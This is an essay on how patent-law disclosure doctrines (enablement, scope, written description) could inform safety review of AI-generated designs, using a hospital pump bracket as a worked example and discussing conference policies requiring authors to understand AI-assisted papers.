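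Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026) reports that USPTO officials said in an April 2026 webinar that they were monitoring what a skilled person equipped with AI can do, and might issue guidance. Messinger, in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*, reports that the office's own AI tools still apply the standard of a conventional skilled person when analysing obviousness.

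If a machine became the skilled person, a disclosure could be sufficient even though no unaided human could follow it. Suppose the bracket's supplier submits a hundred thousand coordinates and a 4,000-page log of the optimisation run. An AI system might read the file in minutes and produce a perfect copy of the bracket, which would show that the instructions work. The hospital's engineer, who could not read the log in a month, would still not know whether the bracket was suitable for an oxygen pump.

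This might be tolerable for a patent, since the public could use similar machines to make the bracket, but it would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to let human experts check designs. The required disclosure would also shrink over time. Patent law already accepts that a document that disclosed too little in 1990 might have been adequate in 1996, because people in the field knew more by then. With a machine as the reader, suppliers could submit thinner files every time the machines improved, even though the engineers reading them would need as much explanation as before.

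### Objections to a human reader

The best argument against requiring that a human be able to follow the explanation is that experts already rely on machines. Nobody expects an engineer to calculate the stresses in a bracket by hand, and an AI system can read a 4,000-page log without getting tired. Some good designs may also be too complicated for any person to follow unaided, and a strict requirement would keep them out of use.

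These are good reasons to let the reader use AI tools, but weaker reasons to replace the reader with one. Gierse and colleagues note that a language model can give different answers to the same question, depending on its settings and on chance. Someone would have to decide who runs the model, how many times, and what to do when the answers conflict. Carpmaels' *AI and inventive step* adds that an AI system's suggestions may be too unreliable to act on if it cannot explain how it reached them. In safety review, a model similar to the one that designed the bracket might also make the same mistake when checking it.

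Kahwaji argues that the standard should be human-centred because patents rest on a bargain with human society. When deciding whether to use a design, there is a more practical reason for the explanation to be clear to a human. A person has to answer for the decision, and they can't defend it if all they know is that a machine rated the file as clear.

A workable compromise is a rule that specifies the reader's qualifications, the number of hours they have, the tools they may use and the tests they may run. The reader could use AI to search the file, convert formats and run calculations, but would have to explain in their own words why the design works and check some of the steps without AI. The disclosure would fail if the reader could not finish within these limits because the file was unclear or incomplete.

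A fixed review budget gives up some of the flexibility that courts wanted when they refused to set a numerical cutoff for experimentation. Courts can be flexible because they usually judge experimentation afterwards, with evidence from both sides, but a supplier preparing a file needs to know the standard in advance. Regulators could set different budgets for different kinds of design and let a supplier with an unusually complicated design pay for a longer review.

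A budget could also tempt suppliers to write explanations that are easy to read but leave out the awkward parts. Choosing the reader independently and letting the reader decide which steps to check would both help. Even so, a reader may finish on time and feel confident but be wrong. Only experiments on how well people check AI output can show how often that happens.

### A worked budget for one review

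The budget below is for the hospital's oxygen pump bracket, which needs a mechanistic account because a failure could immediately harm patients. All the figures are invented for illustration. The regulator appoints a mechanical engineer who has a degree, has five years' experience designing metal parts that vibrate, and has never worked for the supplier. A specialist in metal printing helps with one step.

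| Task | Hours | Tools | Permitted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file and explain what each decisive feature does | 6 | No AI tools | None |
| Rebuild the computer model from the recipe and repeat the supplier's main stress calculation | 8 | Simulation software, and an AI assistant for file conversion and scripts | One simulation of the original design |
| Predict the effect of three changes, then simulate them | 6 | No AI tools until the predictions are in writing | Three simulations |
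| Test printed brackets | 12 | Vibration rig | Two brackets as designed and two without the curved rib |
| Check the alloy and printer settings (printing specialist) | 4 | Manufacturer's data | None |
| Write the decision and the reasons for it | 4 | Word processor | None |
| Total | 40 | | 4 simulations and 4 physical tests |

The engineer records how long each task takes. In a 1973 case about a message-switching system, experts swore that a skilled engineer could build and program it from a diagram of labelled boxes. The court was unconvinced, partly because nobody had said how many programmers or hours the work would need. The engineer may also ask the supplier questions, but the answers have to go into the file so that the next reader has them too.

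Suppose the engineer spends the full eight hours allowed for rebuilding the model, and the stresses still do not match because the supplier left out the direction in which the printer lays down the metal. The engineer stops, returns the file and names the missing information, much as a patent examiner must. The supplier adds it, and the rebuilt model gives the right stresses.

The engineer next predicts that removing the rib will make little difference, that thickening the base will stiffen the bracket, and that cold weather will not matter. The simulations confirm only the prediction about the base. The engineer followed every sentence of the supplier's explanation but could not use it to predict how the bracket behaves. The supplier would have to provide a better explanation before the engineer spent any of the twelve hours on the vibration rig.

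## How much of a design's range the explanation must cover

A supplier may explain the pump bracket well at one size and one temperature, then ask to sell it in twenty sizes for use anywhere from a heated ward to a roof in winter. Even if the reader can follow the explanation, someone has to decide how far permission should extend beyond that size and temperature.

A patent claim can be only as broad as what the inventor teaches. An inventor who teaches readers how to make one glue can claim that glue, but to claim every glue of a certain kind, the inventor has to teach readers how to make them all. Courts have been arguing about what it takes to teach a whole class of things since at least 1854. Under the same rule, permission to deploy an AI-generated design should cover only the operating range that its explanation covers.

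### Twenty-six antibodies and a claim to millions

The current American rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023). Receptors remove LDL ("bad") cholesterol from the blood, and a protein called PCSK9 destroys those receptors. An antibody can prevent this by attaching to PCSK9's "sweet spot," 15 of its 692 amino acids. Amgen and Sanofi each developed such an antibody as a drug and patented it in 2011, identifying it by its amino acid sequence. Nobody challenged those patents in this case.

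In 2014 Amgen obtained two more patents, which claimed every antibody that binds to particular amino acids in the sweet spot and blocks PCSK9 from binding to the receptors. Amgen now defined the antibodies by what they do instead of what they are made of. It sued Sanofi for infringement.

Amgen's specification gave the sequences of 26 antibodies that did both jobs, and the three-dimensional structures of two of them. The trial court put the number of candidates at millions or more. To find the others, Amgen offered scientists two methods:

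- The "roadmap" told them to make a range of antibodies, test which ones bind to PCSK9, test which of those bind to the sweet spot, and then test which of those block the protein from reaching the receptors.
- "Conservative substitution" told them to take an antibody that works, replace some of its amino acids with similar ones, and test whether the result still works.

Justice Gorsuch had no doubt that scientists could make the 26 antibodies, and even Sanofi conceded this. But the Court considered the two methods "little more than two research assignments." The roadmap described the trial and error by which Amgen had found its own antibodies. Substitution was also uncertain, because scientists could not always predict what changing even one amino acid would do.

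Gorsuch borrowed an analogy from a brief by law professors. An inventor finds 26 combinations that open a lock with 100 tumblers, each with 20 positions, and then claims all the combinations that open it. The lock has 20¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 1 followed by 130 zeros. If the inventor told others to try settings at random and write down the ones that work, they would find some, but they would know no more than the inventor did about whether the next setting would work.

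The Court relied on three older cases. In 1854 it refused to let Samuel Morse claim every use of electric current to print characters at a distance, but upheld the seven claims limited to the telegraph he had designed. In 1928 it rejected a claim to any starch glue that performed as well as animal glue, because a gluemaker could identify the right starches only through elaborate experiments. The third case, about light bulbs, is the most useful for AI-generated designs.

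### Bamboo and the quality common to a class

William Sawyer and Albon Man made a lamp with a conductor of carbonised paper. The lamp did not work well and soon went out of use, but their patent claimed conductors made from any fibrous or textile material. Thomas Edison sent people around the world to collect bamboo, and found a Japanese kind that worked very well because its fibres were more nearly parallel than those of other woods. Sawyer and Man sued, and lost in 1895. Most fibrous and textile materials did not work, and nothing in the patent helped a lampmaker choose among them.

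The Court said the broad claim might have survived if Sawyer and Man had identified a quality common to these materials that made them especially suitable. In *Amgen*, Gorsuch turned this into a general principle that a few examples may be enough to support a claim to a whole class if the specification also discloses "some general quality" running through the class that makes it fit for the purpose.

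This comes close to requiring a mechanistic account. An inventor who knows why an invention works can teach much more with the same number of examples. If Sawyer and Man had discovered that parallel fibres matter, a reader could have looked at a new plant under a microscope and made a reasonable guess about whether it would work. Seymore's proposal to reward explanations with broader claims therefore already has some support in the case law.

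A patent that claims a small class still needs to disclose a common quality. The Court cited a 1928 decision that rejected claims to treating rubber with a group of only fifty to one hundred chemicals. The patent had not disclosed a common quality that made them all effective.

Readers may still have to experiment somewhat. In 1846 the Court upheld a patent on mixing coal dust into clay to make bricks, although brickmakers sometimes had to adjust the proportions to suit their clay. In 1916 it upheld one on a process for separating metal from ore, although each ore needed preliminary tests. In both cases the reader started with a method that worked and adjusted it, whereas Amgen's readers had to search for something that worked. Similarly, a bracket supplier could leave the installer to choose a bolt that suits the wall, but not to find out which sizes of bracket crack.

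Amgen complained that the Federal Circuit had counted how long it would take to make every antibody in the class. The Supreme Court agreed that this would be the wrong measure, but doubted that the Federal Circuit had used it. Likewise, a deployment rule should not require a supplier to build every variant of a bracket, as long as the supplier can explain what the variants have in common and why that keeps them from breaking.

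The line between adjusting and searching can also move as tools improve. Amgen's own expert testified that translating a sequence into a known three-dimensional structure was still impossible and would win somebody a Nobel Prize. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared one in 2024 for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Better prediction could make parts of a search like Amgen's routine, although an antibody with the predicted shape might still fail to block its target.

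### Two treatment patents in 2026

In *Teva v. Eli Lilly*, three years after *Amgen*, the Federal Circuit upheld a claim that relied on a broad class of antibodies (Morgan Lewis, *Federal Circuit Breathes New Life into Methods Claiming Use of an Antibody*, 2026). Teva's patents covered treating headaches by giving a person any humanised antibody that blocks CGRP, a protein involved in migraine. A humanised antibody is one from another animal, usually a mouse, that scientists have altered to resemble a human antibody. Teva's specification described several mouse antibodies but only one humanised one.

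A jury found for Teva, but the trial judge set the verdict aside for inadequate disclosure. The Federal Circuit restored the verdict in April 2026. It held that Teva had invented a use for the antibodies, not the antibodies themselves. Scientists already knew of antibodies that block CGRP, as Lilly had said when it challenged Teva's patents in earlier proceedings. Lilly had also called humanising an antibody "a well-established and routine procedure."

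Lilly argued that Teva, like Amgen, had left scientists a research assignment. The court replied that the assignment here would have been to find out which of the antibodies treat headaches, and that the specification had already disclosed that all of them do. Making more of the antibodies would be closer to optional extra work.

Rose Hughes called the decision a "remarkable departure" from what people might have expected after *Amgen* (*Be careful what you wish for*, 2026). Lilly asked the full court to rehear the case and said the ruling opened a "truck-sized hole" in disclosure law (Law360, *Eli Lilly Urges Full Fed. Circ. To Scrap Teva's $177M IP Win*). Two other drug companies, Merck Sharp & Dohme and Ipsen, objected that the court had made the outcome depend on the format of the claim, although Teva's method cannot work without the antibodies (*Brief of Merck Sharp Dohme LLC and Ipsen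 Biopharmaceuticals Inc*, 2026). Even Amgen and Sanofi, opponents in *Amgen*, jointly asked for a rehearing (Law360, *Amgen, Sanofi Team Up To Urge En Banc Antibody IP Review*). The full court refused, over a dissent by one judge who thought the ruling "creates confusion" (Law360, *Eli Lilly Loses Full Fed. Circ. Bid To Nix Teva's $177M IP*).

The critics are right that wording should not decide how much an inventor has to teach. A supplier should not be able to provide less evidence by rewording "permission for this family of brackets" as "permission to hold up pumps using brackets of this family". But the result in *Teva* is easier to defend if it rests on what the antibodies have in common. If blocking CGRP is what relieves the headache, every antibody that blocks it should help. Sawyer and Man failed to find a general quality of this kind. A safety reviewer would want more evidence than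 the jury needed, because one humanised example is a small sample from which to judge a class.

In July 2026, the same court agreed with a trial judge who had set aside a $107.5 million jury verdict in 2024. Judge Alan Lourie wrote the opinion in *Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP* (2026). The patents concerned a lung cancer associated with an overactive protein called EGFR. The existing drugs gefitinib and erlotinib attach to EGFR temporarily, and tumours can become resistant to them. Wyeth claimed a method of treating resistant tumours with a daily "unit dosage" of a compound that bonds irreversibly to a particular place on the protein. According to the specification, any compound that binds there would work.

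Wyeth had tested three such compounds on cancer cells in the laboratory, where they killed more of the cells with a mutated EGFR. For patients, the specification gave a general range of 0.5 to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and a "projected" total of 1 to 1,000 milligrams a day, but no example of a dose. For a 70-kilogram patient, the top of the general range would be 70 grams a day, seventy times the top of the projected total.

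AstraZeneca presented evidence, which Wyeth did not rebut, that for two of the compounds every effective dose in the disclosed ranges was more than a human could tolerate. One inventor agreed that the concentrations in the patents were five times higher than doctors could give to patients. The specification also stated that the skilled person "is aware of the effective dose for each patient," so the reader had to supply what the patent claimed.

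Wyeth objected that the trial judge had brought in safety standards that belong to the FDA. Lourie disagreed. The claims required a dose that doctors could give a patient daily to treat the disease, and the toxicity evidence showed that readers could not tell from the patent which doses met that requirement. Inventors may still claim a range of doses without clinical data. But Wyeth had limited its claims to dosage forms for patients and disclosed no actual dose for any of the compounds. Cooley's *Enablement Risks for Method of Treatment Claims After Wyeth v. AstraZeneca* (2026) notes that companies frequently apply for treatment patents before clinical data exist, so the decision could affect many of them.

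National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Finds Method-of-Treatment Claims Including In Vivo Dosing Limitations* (2026) calls *Wyeth* and *Teva* mirror images. The two decisions are consistent if the test is whether the inventor connected the evidence to everything in the claim. In the court's view, Teva had established that the whole class relieved headaches, while Wyeth never showed how to get from cells in a dish to a dose for a person. The court's treatment of jury verdicts on this question is harder to predict. Patently-O's *When Juries Don’t Matter* (2025) observed after *Seagen v. Daiichi Sankyo* that the court had recently become more willing to overturn verdicts about disclosure, but the court then restored one in *Teva*.

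*Wyeth* is the more useful case for someone checking a design. A bracket on a vibration rig, like a cancer cell in a dish, is a convenient stand-in for what matters. The supplier has to explain why results on the rig apply to a pump on a hospital wall. A file that gives a "projected" load of 1 to 1,000 kilograms, with a note that a competent installer will know the right load, should fail for the same reasons that Wyeth's patents did.

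### Why "the full scope" cannot mean everything

Europe similarly requires a disclosure to work across the whole range claimed, as in decision T 0149/21 of the European Patent Office's appeal boards.

Nobody could meet the American or the European rule if courts took it literally. Masur and Ouellette point out that most claims have no upper limit. The hepatitis claims in *Wands* covered antibodies that bound to the virus protein with *at least* a stated strength. An antibody that bound a million times more strongly would fall within them, and no inventor could have taught anyone to make it. Similarly, a claim to "a bracket comprising a curved rib" covers any bracket with a curved rib, whatever else people might add to it.

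Masur and Ouellette say that limiting inventors to what they have actually built would make patents nearly worthless. It is hardest to decide how much a patent must explain when a claim covers technology that nobody had invented when the inventor applied. The Federal Circuit upheld such claims in a 2025 case about the heart drug Entresto. In *Patent Disclosure and After-Arising Technologies*, Masur and Ouellette (2025) argue that the court should move the law further in that direction and correct some of its reasoning. If later technology does not count against a patent, "full scope" means roughly what a skilled person could have made at the time of filing, rather than everything the claim's words might later cover.

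In *The Death of the Genus Claim* (2021), Dmitry Karshtedt, Mark Lemley and Seymore argued more broadly that the Federal Circuit had made genus claims almost impossible to defend in chemistry and biotechnology. A genus claim covers a group of related things, such as all the molecules with a certain core structure. Courts used to ask whether a reader could make and use members of the group without too much work. Now, they said, a challenger could win by showing that the group was very large and that nobody could say in advance exactly which members would work. Once the genus claim was lost, a rival could escape the patent by making a small change to a molecule.

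Lemley filed a brief in *Amgen* urging the Supreme Court to rule for Amgen, the patent owner. The Court left the balance of incentives to Congress. The brief's argument is convincing against a rule that demands certainty about every member of a group, but less so as a defence of Amgen's own claims. Amgen defined its group as the antibodies that worked, so a scientist with a new antibody could not tell whether it belonged without running the tests.

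These problems are easier to solve for deployment. A regulator can set an upper and a lower limit on every condition that matters, so a permission never has to be open-ended. The supplier of a safe bracket also doesn't need permission for a whole family of brackets to keep imitators away. If the permitted range is too narrow, the supplier can submit more tests, which takes time but doesn't let a competitor take the design.

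A deployment rule can therefore be stricter than patent law about range. It should also exclude designs that depend on later technology, which patents can sometimes cover. An inventor may deserve some control over brackets printed in an alloy that nobody has developed yet, but a reviewer has no grounds for approving them.

### Counting the combinations for one bracket

How burdensome a strict rule is depends on how many conditions an explanation can cover without each one being tested. Suppose the supplier of the pump bracket asks for permission covering a range of values for each of five variables: the load from the pipes (100 to 500 newtons), the temperature (−20 to 40 °C), the pump's vibration frequency (10 to 100 cycles per second, or hertz), the thickness of the metal (4 to 6 millimetres) and the mass of the pump (2 to 4 kilograms). These figures are invented.

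Ten values for each of the five variables would give 100,000 combinations. At ten tests a day, testing them all would take about 27 years, and a sixth variable with ten values would raise that to about 270. The supplier has done twelve tests, one for each combination of two loads, two temperatures and three frequencies, and the bracket passed them all. Every test used a bracket 5 millimetres thick and a pump of 3 kilograms.

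Interpolation means estimating what happens between the tested points. The mechanism justifies it for the load, because metal obeys Hooke's law up to its elastic limit. If the bracket stays well below that limit at 500 newtons, the stress at 300 newtons will be halfway between the stresses at 100 and 500, so the two tested loads are enough. The tested temperatures may be enough too, if data on the alloy show that it does not suddenly become brittle between them.

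Vibration frequency is different. A bracket holding a pump behaves roughly like a weight on a spring, and has a natural frequency at which it shakes most. If f is the pump's frequency and f₀ the natural frequency, the movement is larger than it would be under a steady force of the same size by a factor of

A = 1 / √[(1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²], where r = f / f₀

and ζ measures how quickly vibrations die away. Suppose that f₀ is 80 hertz and ζ is 0.02. The supplier tested the bracket at 20, 60 and 100 hertz, where A is about 1.1, 2.3 and 1.8. A reviewer who drew a line between the last two points would expect about 2 at 80 hertz. The formula gives 25. The bracket could pass all twelve tests and break the first time someone ran the pump at 80 hertz.

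Testing every combination of the highest and lowest values would take only 2⁵, or 32, tests. But those tests would run this bracket only at 10 and 100 hertz, so they would miss the frequency where it shakes most.

The same explanation also shows how to avoid the danger. If the bracket bends like a plate, its stiffness rises with the cube of its thickness t, and its natural frequency is proportional to √(t³ / m), where m is the mass of the pump. The reviewer can calculate f₀ for the most extreme versions from the tested version's 80 hertz. At half the natural frequency, A is only about 1.3, so the reviewer might set the limit there.

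| Version | Natural frequency | Highest permitted pump frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm, 3 kg (tested) | 80 Hz | 40 Hz |
| 4 mm, 4 kg | 50 Hz | 25 Hz |
| 4 mm, 2 kg | 70 Hz | 35 Hz |
| 6 mm, 4 kg | 91 Hz | 46 Hz |
| 6 mm, 2 kg | 129 Hz | 64 Hz |

The thin bracket with the heavy pump has a natural frequency close to 50 hertz. The dangerous speeds depend on the bracket and pump, so the supplier's successful test at 60 hertz on a thicker bracket doesn't justify running this version at a similar speed. The reviewer could limit every version to 25 hertz, or limit each to half its natural frequency. The supplier could still get permission to run the tested version at 60 hertz, where it passed. The supplier asked for 100 hertz, but a pump running at that speed would have to pass through 80 hertz every time it started, so the reviewer should approve it only if the tests included starting and stopping.

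The reviewer should also check the formula, since the bracket's odd ribs may not bend like a plate. The reviewer can mount each of the four untested versions, tap it and record the frequency at which it rings. If the results are close to the table, these four measurements replace tests of most of the 100,000 combinations. If the thin bracket with the heavy pump rings at 38 hertz instead of 50, the explanation is incomplete, and A would be about 1.8 instead of 1.3 at the supposedly safe limit of 25 hertz. The reviewer should then permit only the tested version until the supplier finds out why.

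Even a correct formula does not help if the supplier reruns the AI program for every size. The program might give the 4 millimetre bracket one curved rib and the 6 millimetre bracket three thin ones. Because these are different designs, a reviewer who knows how both behave still knows little about the 5 millimetre bracket, which might have a hole where the ribs were. The supplier could keep one shape and change only its thickness, or submit each shape separately.

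The supplier could also identify a quality that every bracket from the program must have, such as a natural frequency at least twice that of the pump it will hold. The factory could then tap each finished bracket and reject any that rang at too low a frequency, whereas Amgen's scientists had to search for antibodies that worked. This test would address only the danger from vibration, so the supplier would still have to show that each new shape could carry its load.

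## Whether a person must understand the design before submitting it

An AI system could design the pump bracket, run the simulations, work out the permitted pump speeds and write the explanation. An employee of the supplier could then forward the complete file to the hospital without anyone at the company having read it. If the file is clear and covers the whole operating range, the hospital might not care whether anyone at the company understands it.

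The closest rule in patent law is the written description test, which requires a specification to show that the inventor "possessed" the invention. American judges have long disagreed about what possession means and whether the test adds anything to the enablement requirement.

### The possession test in *Ariad*

The leading decision is *Ariad Pharmaceuticals Inc v Eli Lilly and Co* (2010), by the full Federal Circuit. Researchers had discovered NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes when cells meet an infection. The resulting immune response can be harmful in excess, so they reasoned that reducing the protein's activity might relieve some diseases. Their patent claimed methods of reducing that activity using any substance that worked. Ariad and the research institutions behind the patent sued Lilly over two drugs and won a jury verdict.

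The application, filed in 1989, suggested three kinds of molecules that might work:

- Specific inhibitors would stop the protein from attaching to DNA. The application named a natural example, but the inventors did not disclose the DNA sequence for it until 1991.
- Dominantly interfering molecules would be shortened copies of the protein that took its place on the DNA without switching anything on. They could work only if two parts of the protein were separate, and the application did not say whether they were.
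- Decoys would be short pieces of DNA that lured the protein away from its real target. The application listed sequences for them, but said little about their use except that the protein "would bind the decoy."

The Federal Circuit overturned the verdict because it thought the application offered only a research plan. It gave no weight to a 1990 publication reporting that decoys worked, because the publication could not show what the inventors had in 1989.

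Judge Lourie wrote for the majority that a specification must reasonably convey to people skilled in the field that the inventor had possession of the claimed invention on the filing date. He admitted that the word "possession" had "never been very enlightening," because it suggests that an inventor could prove possession with private records. The court preferred "possession as shown in the disclosure," which judges assess only from the "four corners" of the specification. An inventor can therefore pass the test without building anything, if the specification describes the invention definitely enough, but a finished machine does not make up for a specification that fails to describe it.

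### Why the judges disagreed

The majority kept the test separate from enablement partly because section 112 requires a description of the invention and also of how to make and use it. It also relied on older cases, including a 1967 decision on a patent application that described a group of about half a million chemical compounds. The applicants later tried to claim one of them, chlorpropamide, which the application had never mentioned. The court found no "blaze marks" (cuts on trees that mark a trail) leading to that compound. It considered it "beside the point" that a chemist might well have been able to make chlorpropamide.

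Lourie gave the example of a specification that describes only a methyl compound. A chemist could perhaps make the propyl and butyl versions in the same way, which would satisfy enablement. But the majority thought the inventor should not get a patent on those versions if the inventor never mentioned them.

Judge Randall Rader dissented, joined by Judge Richard Linn. Rader read the statute as setting one standard for the whole description: whether it enables a skilled person to make and use the invention. A specification that does this must already identify the invention. In Rader's view, the older cases only stopped applicants from adding new material after filing, and the possession test gave the public no benefit beyond enablement. Rader also thought it made little sense to ask an imagined reader what a real inventor had in mind. "Inventors, to my knowledge, are always quite certain that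 they possess their invention," he wrote. The dissenters also complained that the majority had not set boundaries for its test.

Judge Arthur Gajarsa voted with the majority but called the statute "a model of legislative ambiguity" and doubted that the separate test mattered much. He cited Dennis Crouch's study of 2,858 appeal board decisions from the first half of 2009, which found that dropping the test would not have changed any of the outcomes, provided examiners could still reject late additions.

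That is good evidence that the two tests usually give the same result when people write patents about their own work. It is weaker evidence about AI-generated designs, where Rader's remark about inventors no longer holds. For example, the employee who forwarded the bracket file may not be certain of anything in it.

### Eighty-one chains out of 47 million

*Seagen v. Daiichi Sankyo*, decided in December 2025, shows how the possession test applies to very long lists. The patent covered drugs attached to antibodies by a linker that has to be cut inside the patient's cells. According to IP Update's *From genus to subgenus* (2025), Seagen's 2004 application listed 83 amino acids that could go into a four-part section of the linker. That allows 83⁴, or 47,458,321, combinations.

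The patent claimed only the combinations made entirely of glycine and phenylalanine. There are 81 of these (3⁴, if the two mirror-image forms of phenylalanine count separately), or about one in 586,000. Both amino acids were on the list, but nothing in the application pointed to combinations made only of those two. The inventors testified that they had not thought of such a treatment in 2004. The Federal Circuit reversed a verdict worth more than $41 million.

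Seagen's claim was narrower than its description, whereas the sofa maker in *Gentry* claimed more than its specification supported. Seagen's mistake may be the more common one for AI-generated designs. A supplier could submit a folder of 10,000 brackets and later say that the file had "disclosed" whichever one the hospital bought. The reviewer needs to know which bracket the supplier is proposing and what distinguishes it from the others. The supplier can choose the bracket late, but the file must then identify it and include evidence about it.

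Two weeks before *Seagen*, the same court had overturned a jury verdict in *Duke University v. Sandoz*, another pharmaceutical case, because the specification did not meet the disclosure requirements. Together, the two verdicts were worth more than $80 million. Crouch, writing in Patently-O, thinks the court increasingly reads specifications as legal texts whose meaning judges can decide. In *Ariad*, the court had called possession a question of fact, which is normally for a jury. Crouch also thinks written description and enablement are merging in practice into one question of whether the disclosure is adequate.

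*Seagen* partly supports this. The court found that the patent also failed enablement, because it covered any drug and scientists had to test each combination to learn whether cells would cut it. Even IP Update at one point describes excessive experimentation as a failure of written description. But the two failures concerned different things. A chemist could presumably have made any one of the 81 combinations on request, so written description was still partly a separate test. *Teva* also showed that juries still matter.

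Merging the tests may do little harm in patent law, but in a deployment rule it would hide cases where nobody at the supplier understands a file that anyone can reproduce.

### A complete description with no inventor behind it

Suppose the AI-written bracket file gives every dimension, describes three versions of the curved rib, identifies the best one and explains what it does. A mechanical engineer reading the file would conclude that its author had fully worked out the bracket. The file therefore appears to pass the possession test, even though no person has the idea of the bracket in mind.

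One objection is that nobody possesses this invention, so the filing is false in showing that someone does. The majority in *Ariad* gave this some support by saying that patents are for people who "conceive of the complete and final invention" and disclose it. The reply is that judges assess possession from the document. If an inventor who understands the invention fails because the specification is poor, an applicant who doesn't understand it should pass when the specification is excellent, and any objection to the applicant belongs under a different rule.

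American patent law has a separate inventorship rule for this. The USPTO's guidance of November 2025 treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and requires a person to have conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. An applicant who merely accepted a bracket designed by an AI program may therefore have no inventor to name, however good the specification is.

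Mukherjee and Chang (2026) would loosen that rule. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, they argue that human and machine contributions are often impossible to separate. They would name as inventor the person who directed the work and put the invention into practice, even if the AI system supplied the key insight. For harm, they propose strict or no-fault liability, so that victims would not have to trace the cause to a particular person. These are reasonable ways to decide who owns a design and who pays when it fails, but a reviewer needs help checking the design before it fails. A person can direct a project, or a company can accept liability for it, without being able to explain why the design includes a particular feature, such as a rib.

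For the next reader, only the document matters, because a good explanation is just as useful whether a person or a machine wrote it. But the possession test also relied on the inference that a detailed and coherent description probably came from somebody who had thought the invention through. That inference used to be fairly safe. AI systems can now produce such descriptions easily, so a description is much weaker evidence that anybody has thought the invention through.

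Some authors seem to submit research papers without reading them carefully, whether or not they used AI to write them. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR and ten posted online that still contain blanks or instructions to replace invented results. One states that all its values are "simulated placeholder results." Shah cautions that this does not prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive.

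### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is trying a direct test of human understanding. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee writes that AI tools have made it much easier to generate papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or the area. It says such authors probably couldn't explain their result well or say what should come next. The committee also worried that submissions would rise sharply, from about 800 in each of the two previous years to an expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public submission list showed 1,665 in early November 2026.

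STOC requires every listed author to be human and holds them all fully responsible for the paper's contents. They may use AI to do the research and write the paper, as long as they disclose any substantial use. Each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name and in public.

Every paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the main difficulties. Under the STOC instructions, AI may help with the slides, but an author must present them. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A good talk cannot make up for a bad paper, because authors are not allowed to use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof.

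This last restriction resembles the four-corners rule because the paper must be complete on its own. The video gives reviewers evidence about the authors. The patent system has never required anything like the video, so an applicant for a patent on the bracket would not have to explain the rib on camera.

The videos require a moderate amount of work. Huiberts (2026) notes in *The STOC Video* that the conference had asked authors for videos since 2020, originally because of COVID, so only their role in review is new. Huiberts spends about half a week making a good one, though the committee does not require polish. Watching all 1,665 once would take between 555 and 833 hours. If the committee's 99 members split the videos evenly, each would spend six to eight hours watching, in addition to the time needed to check proofs.

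Authors can also come to understand the work after an AI system has done it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Dana Moshkovitz studied OpenAI's AI-found proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about the difficulty of finding even approximate solutions to certain problems. Moshkovitz worked through the proof with other experts and GPT-6 Astra, then gave two whiteboard talks on it. Aaronson thinks she now probably understands it as well as anyone. Requiring people to understand a design before submitting it would therefore not exclude AI-generated designs. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, reports that conference-quality work done almost entirely by AI is becoming more frequent, so a rule that excluded such work would keep out a good deal of valuable research.

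A recorded talk is a weak test because the author chooses what to talk about and can rehearse it. The machine learning journal TMLR plans instead to require an automated interview for some submissions from January 2027, according to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). The interview will take place before full review, to verify that authors can take responsibility for the work.

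A small trial in August 2026 suggests why. Shah, one of the journal's editors-in-chief, picked ten papers that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to talk. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, one author withdrew, one was too busy and one missed the meeting. Shah held interviews about the other seven papers, and in three of them the authors could not answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant. TMLR's summary is that most authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. The trial shows that a short conversation can expose the problem, but not how common it is among papers in general, because these papers were already heading for rejection.

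### What an interview would tell a reviewer

For the pump bracket, the supplier could name one person who has read the whole file and will answer the reviewer's questions about it without an AI assistant. The answers below are invented.

| Question | Answer | What the reviewer should do next |
|---|---|---|
| What did you ask the program to achieve? | The lightest bracket that holds 500 newtons. We did not mention vibration. | Test vibration first |
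| Which designs did you reject? | Six that cracked at the foot of the rib. | Inspect the same place on this one |
| Which result do you trust least? | The cold test, because we ran it only once. | Repeat the cold test |
| What happens if an installer files off the rib? | I don't know. Nobody tried it. | Forbid changes, or test a bracket without the rib |

A reviewer might have needed days to work out some of this from the file, and might never have discovered the six cracked brackets. An honest "I don't know" is useful too, because it shows the reviewer what the evidence doesn't cover. But a vague answer to a basic question would be a good reason to return the file before spending money on tests.

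None of this is evidence that the bracket is safe. Joseph Newman had a theory of how his surplus-energy machine worked and could no doubt have discussed it for half an hour. Someone can also understand a mistaken calculation and repeat the mistake when explaining it. In the TMLR trial, according to 机器之心, Shah found a major error in a main conclusion of one paper while reading it, and the author later admitted it. A bracket needs the same expert reading, as well as physical tests.

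A fluent speaker may even make the review worse if the reviewer then checks the design less carefully. To guard against this, the reviewer could list the necessary tests before the interview, and afterwards add tests but not remove any. A reviewer could also reject a sound design because the engineer was nervous or working in a second language and explained it badly. STOC lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk, which is tolerable when the author loses a place at a conference. A hospital that needs the bracket should let the supplier answer in writing or send somebody else to explain the design.

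Requiring someone to understand why a design works would exclude useful designs that nobody can explain, as was the case with early aspirin. The named person should instead have to understand the submission: what the design is for, where each result came from, what failed, and what nobody knows. If the design also needs a mechanistic account, that person should be able to explain it and use it to predict the effect of a change the reviewer chooses. The employee who only forwarded the bracket file could not meet either requirement, but an engineer at the company might be able to after a week of reading and testing.

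## What to disclose when the design is a trained model

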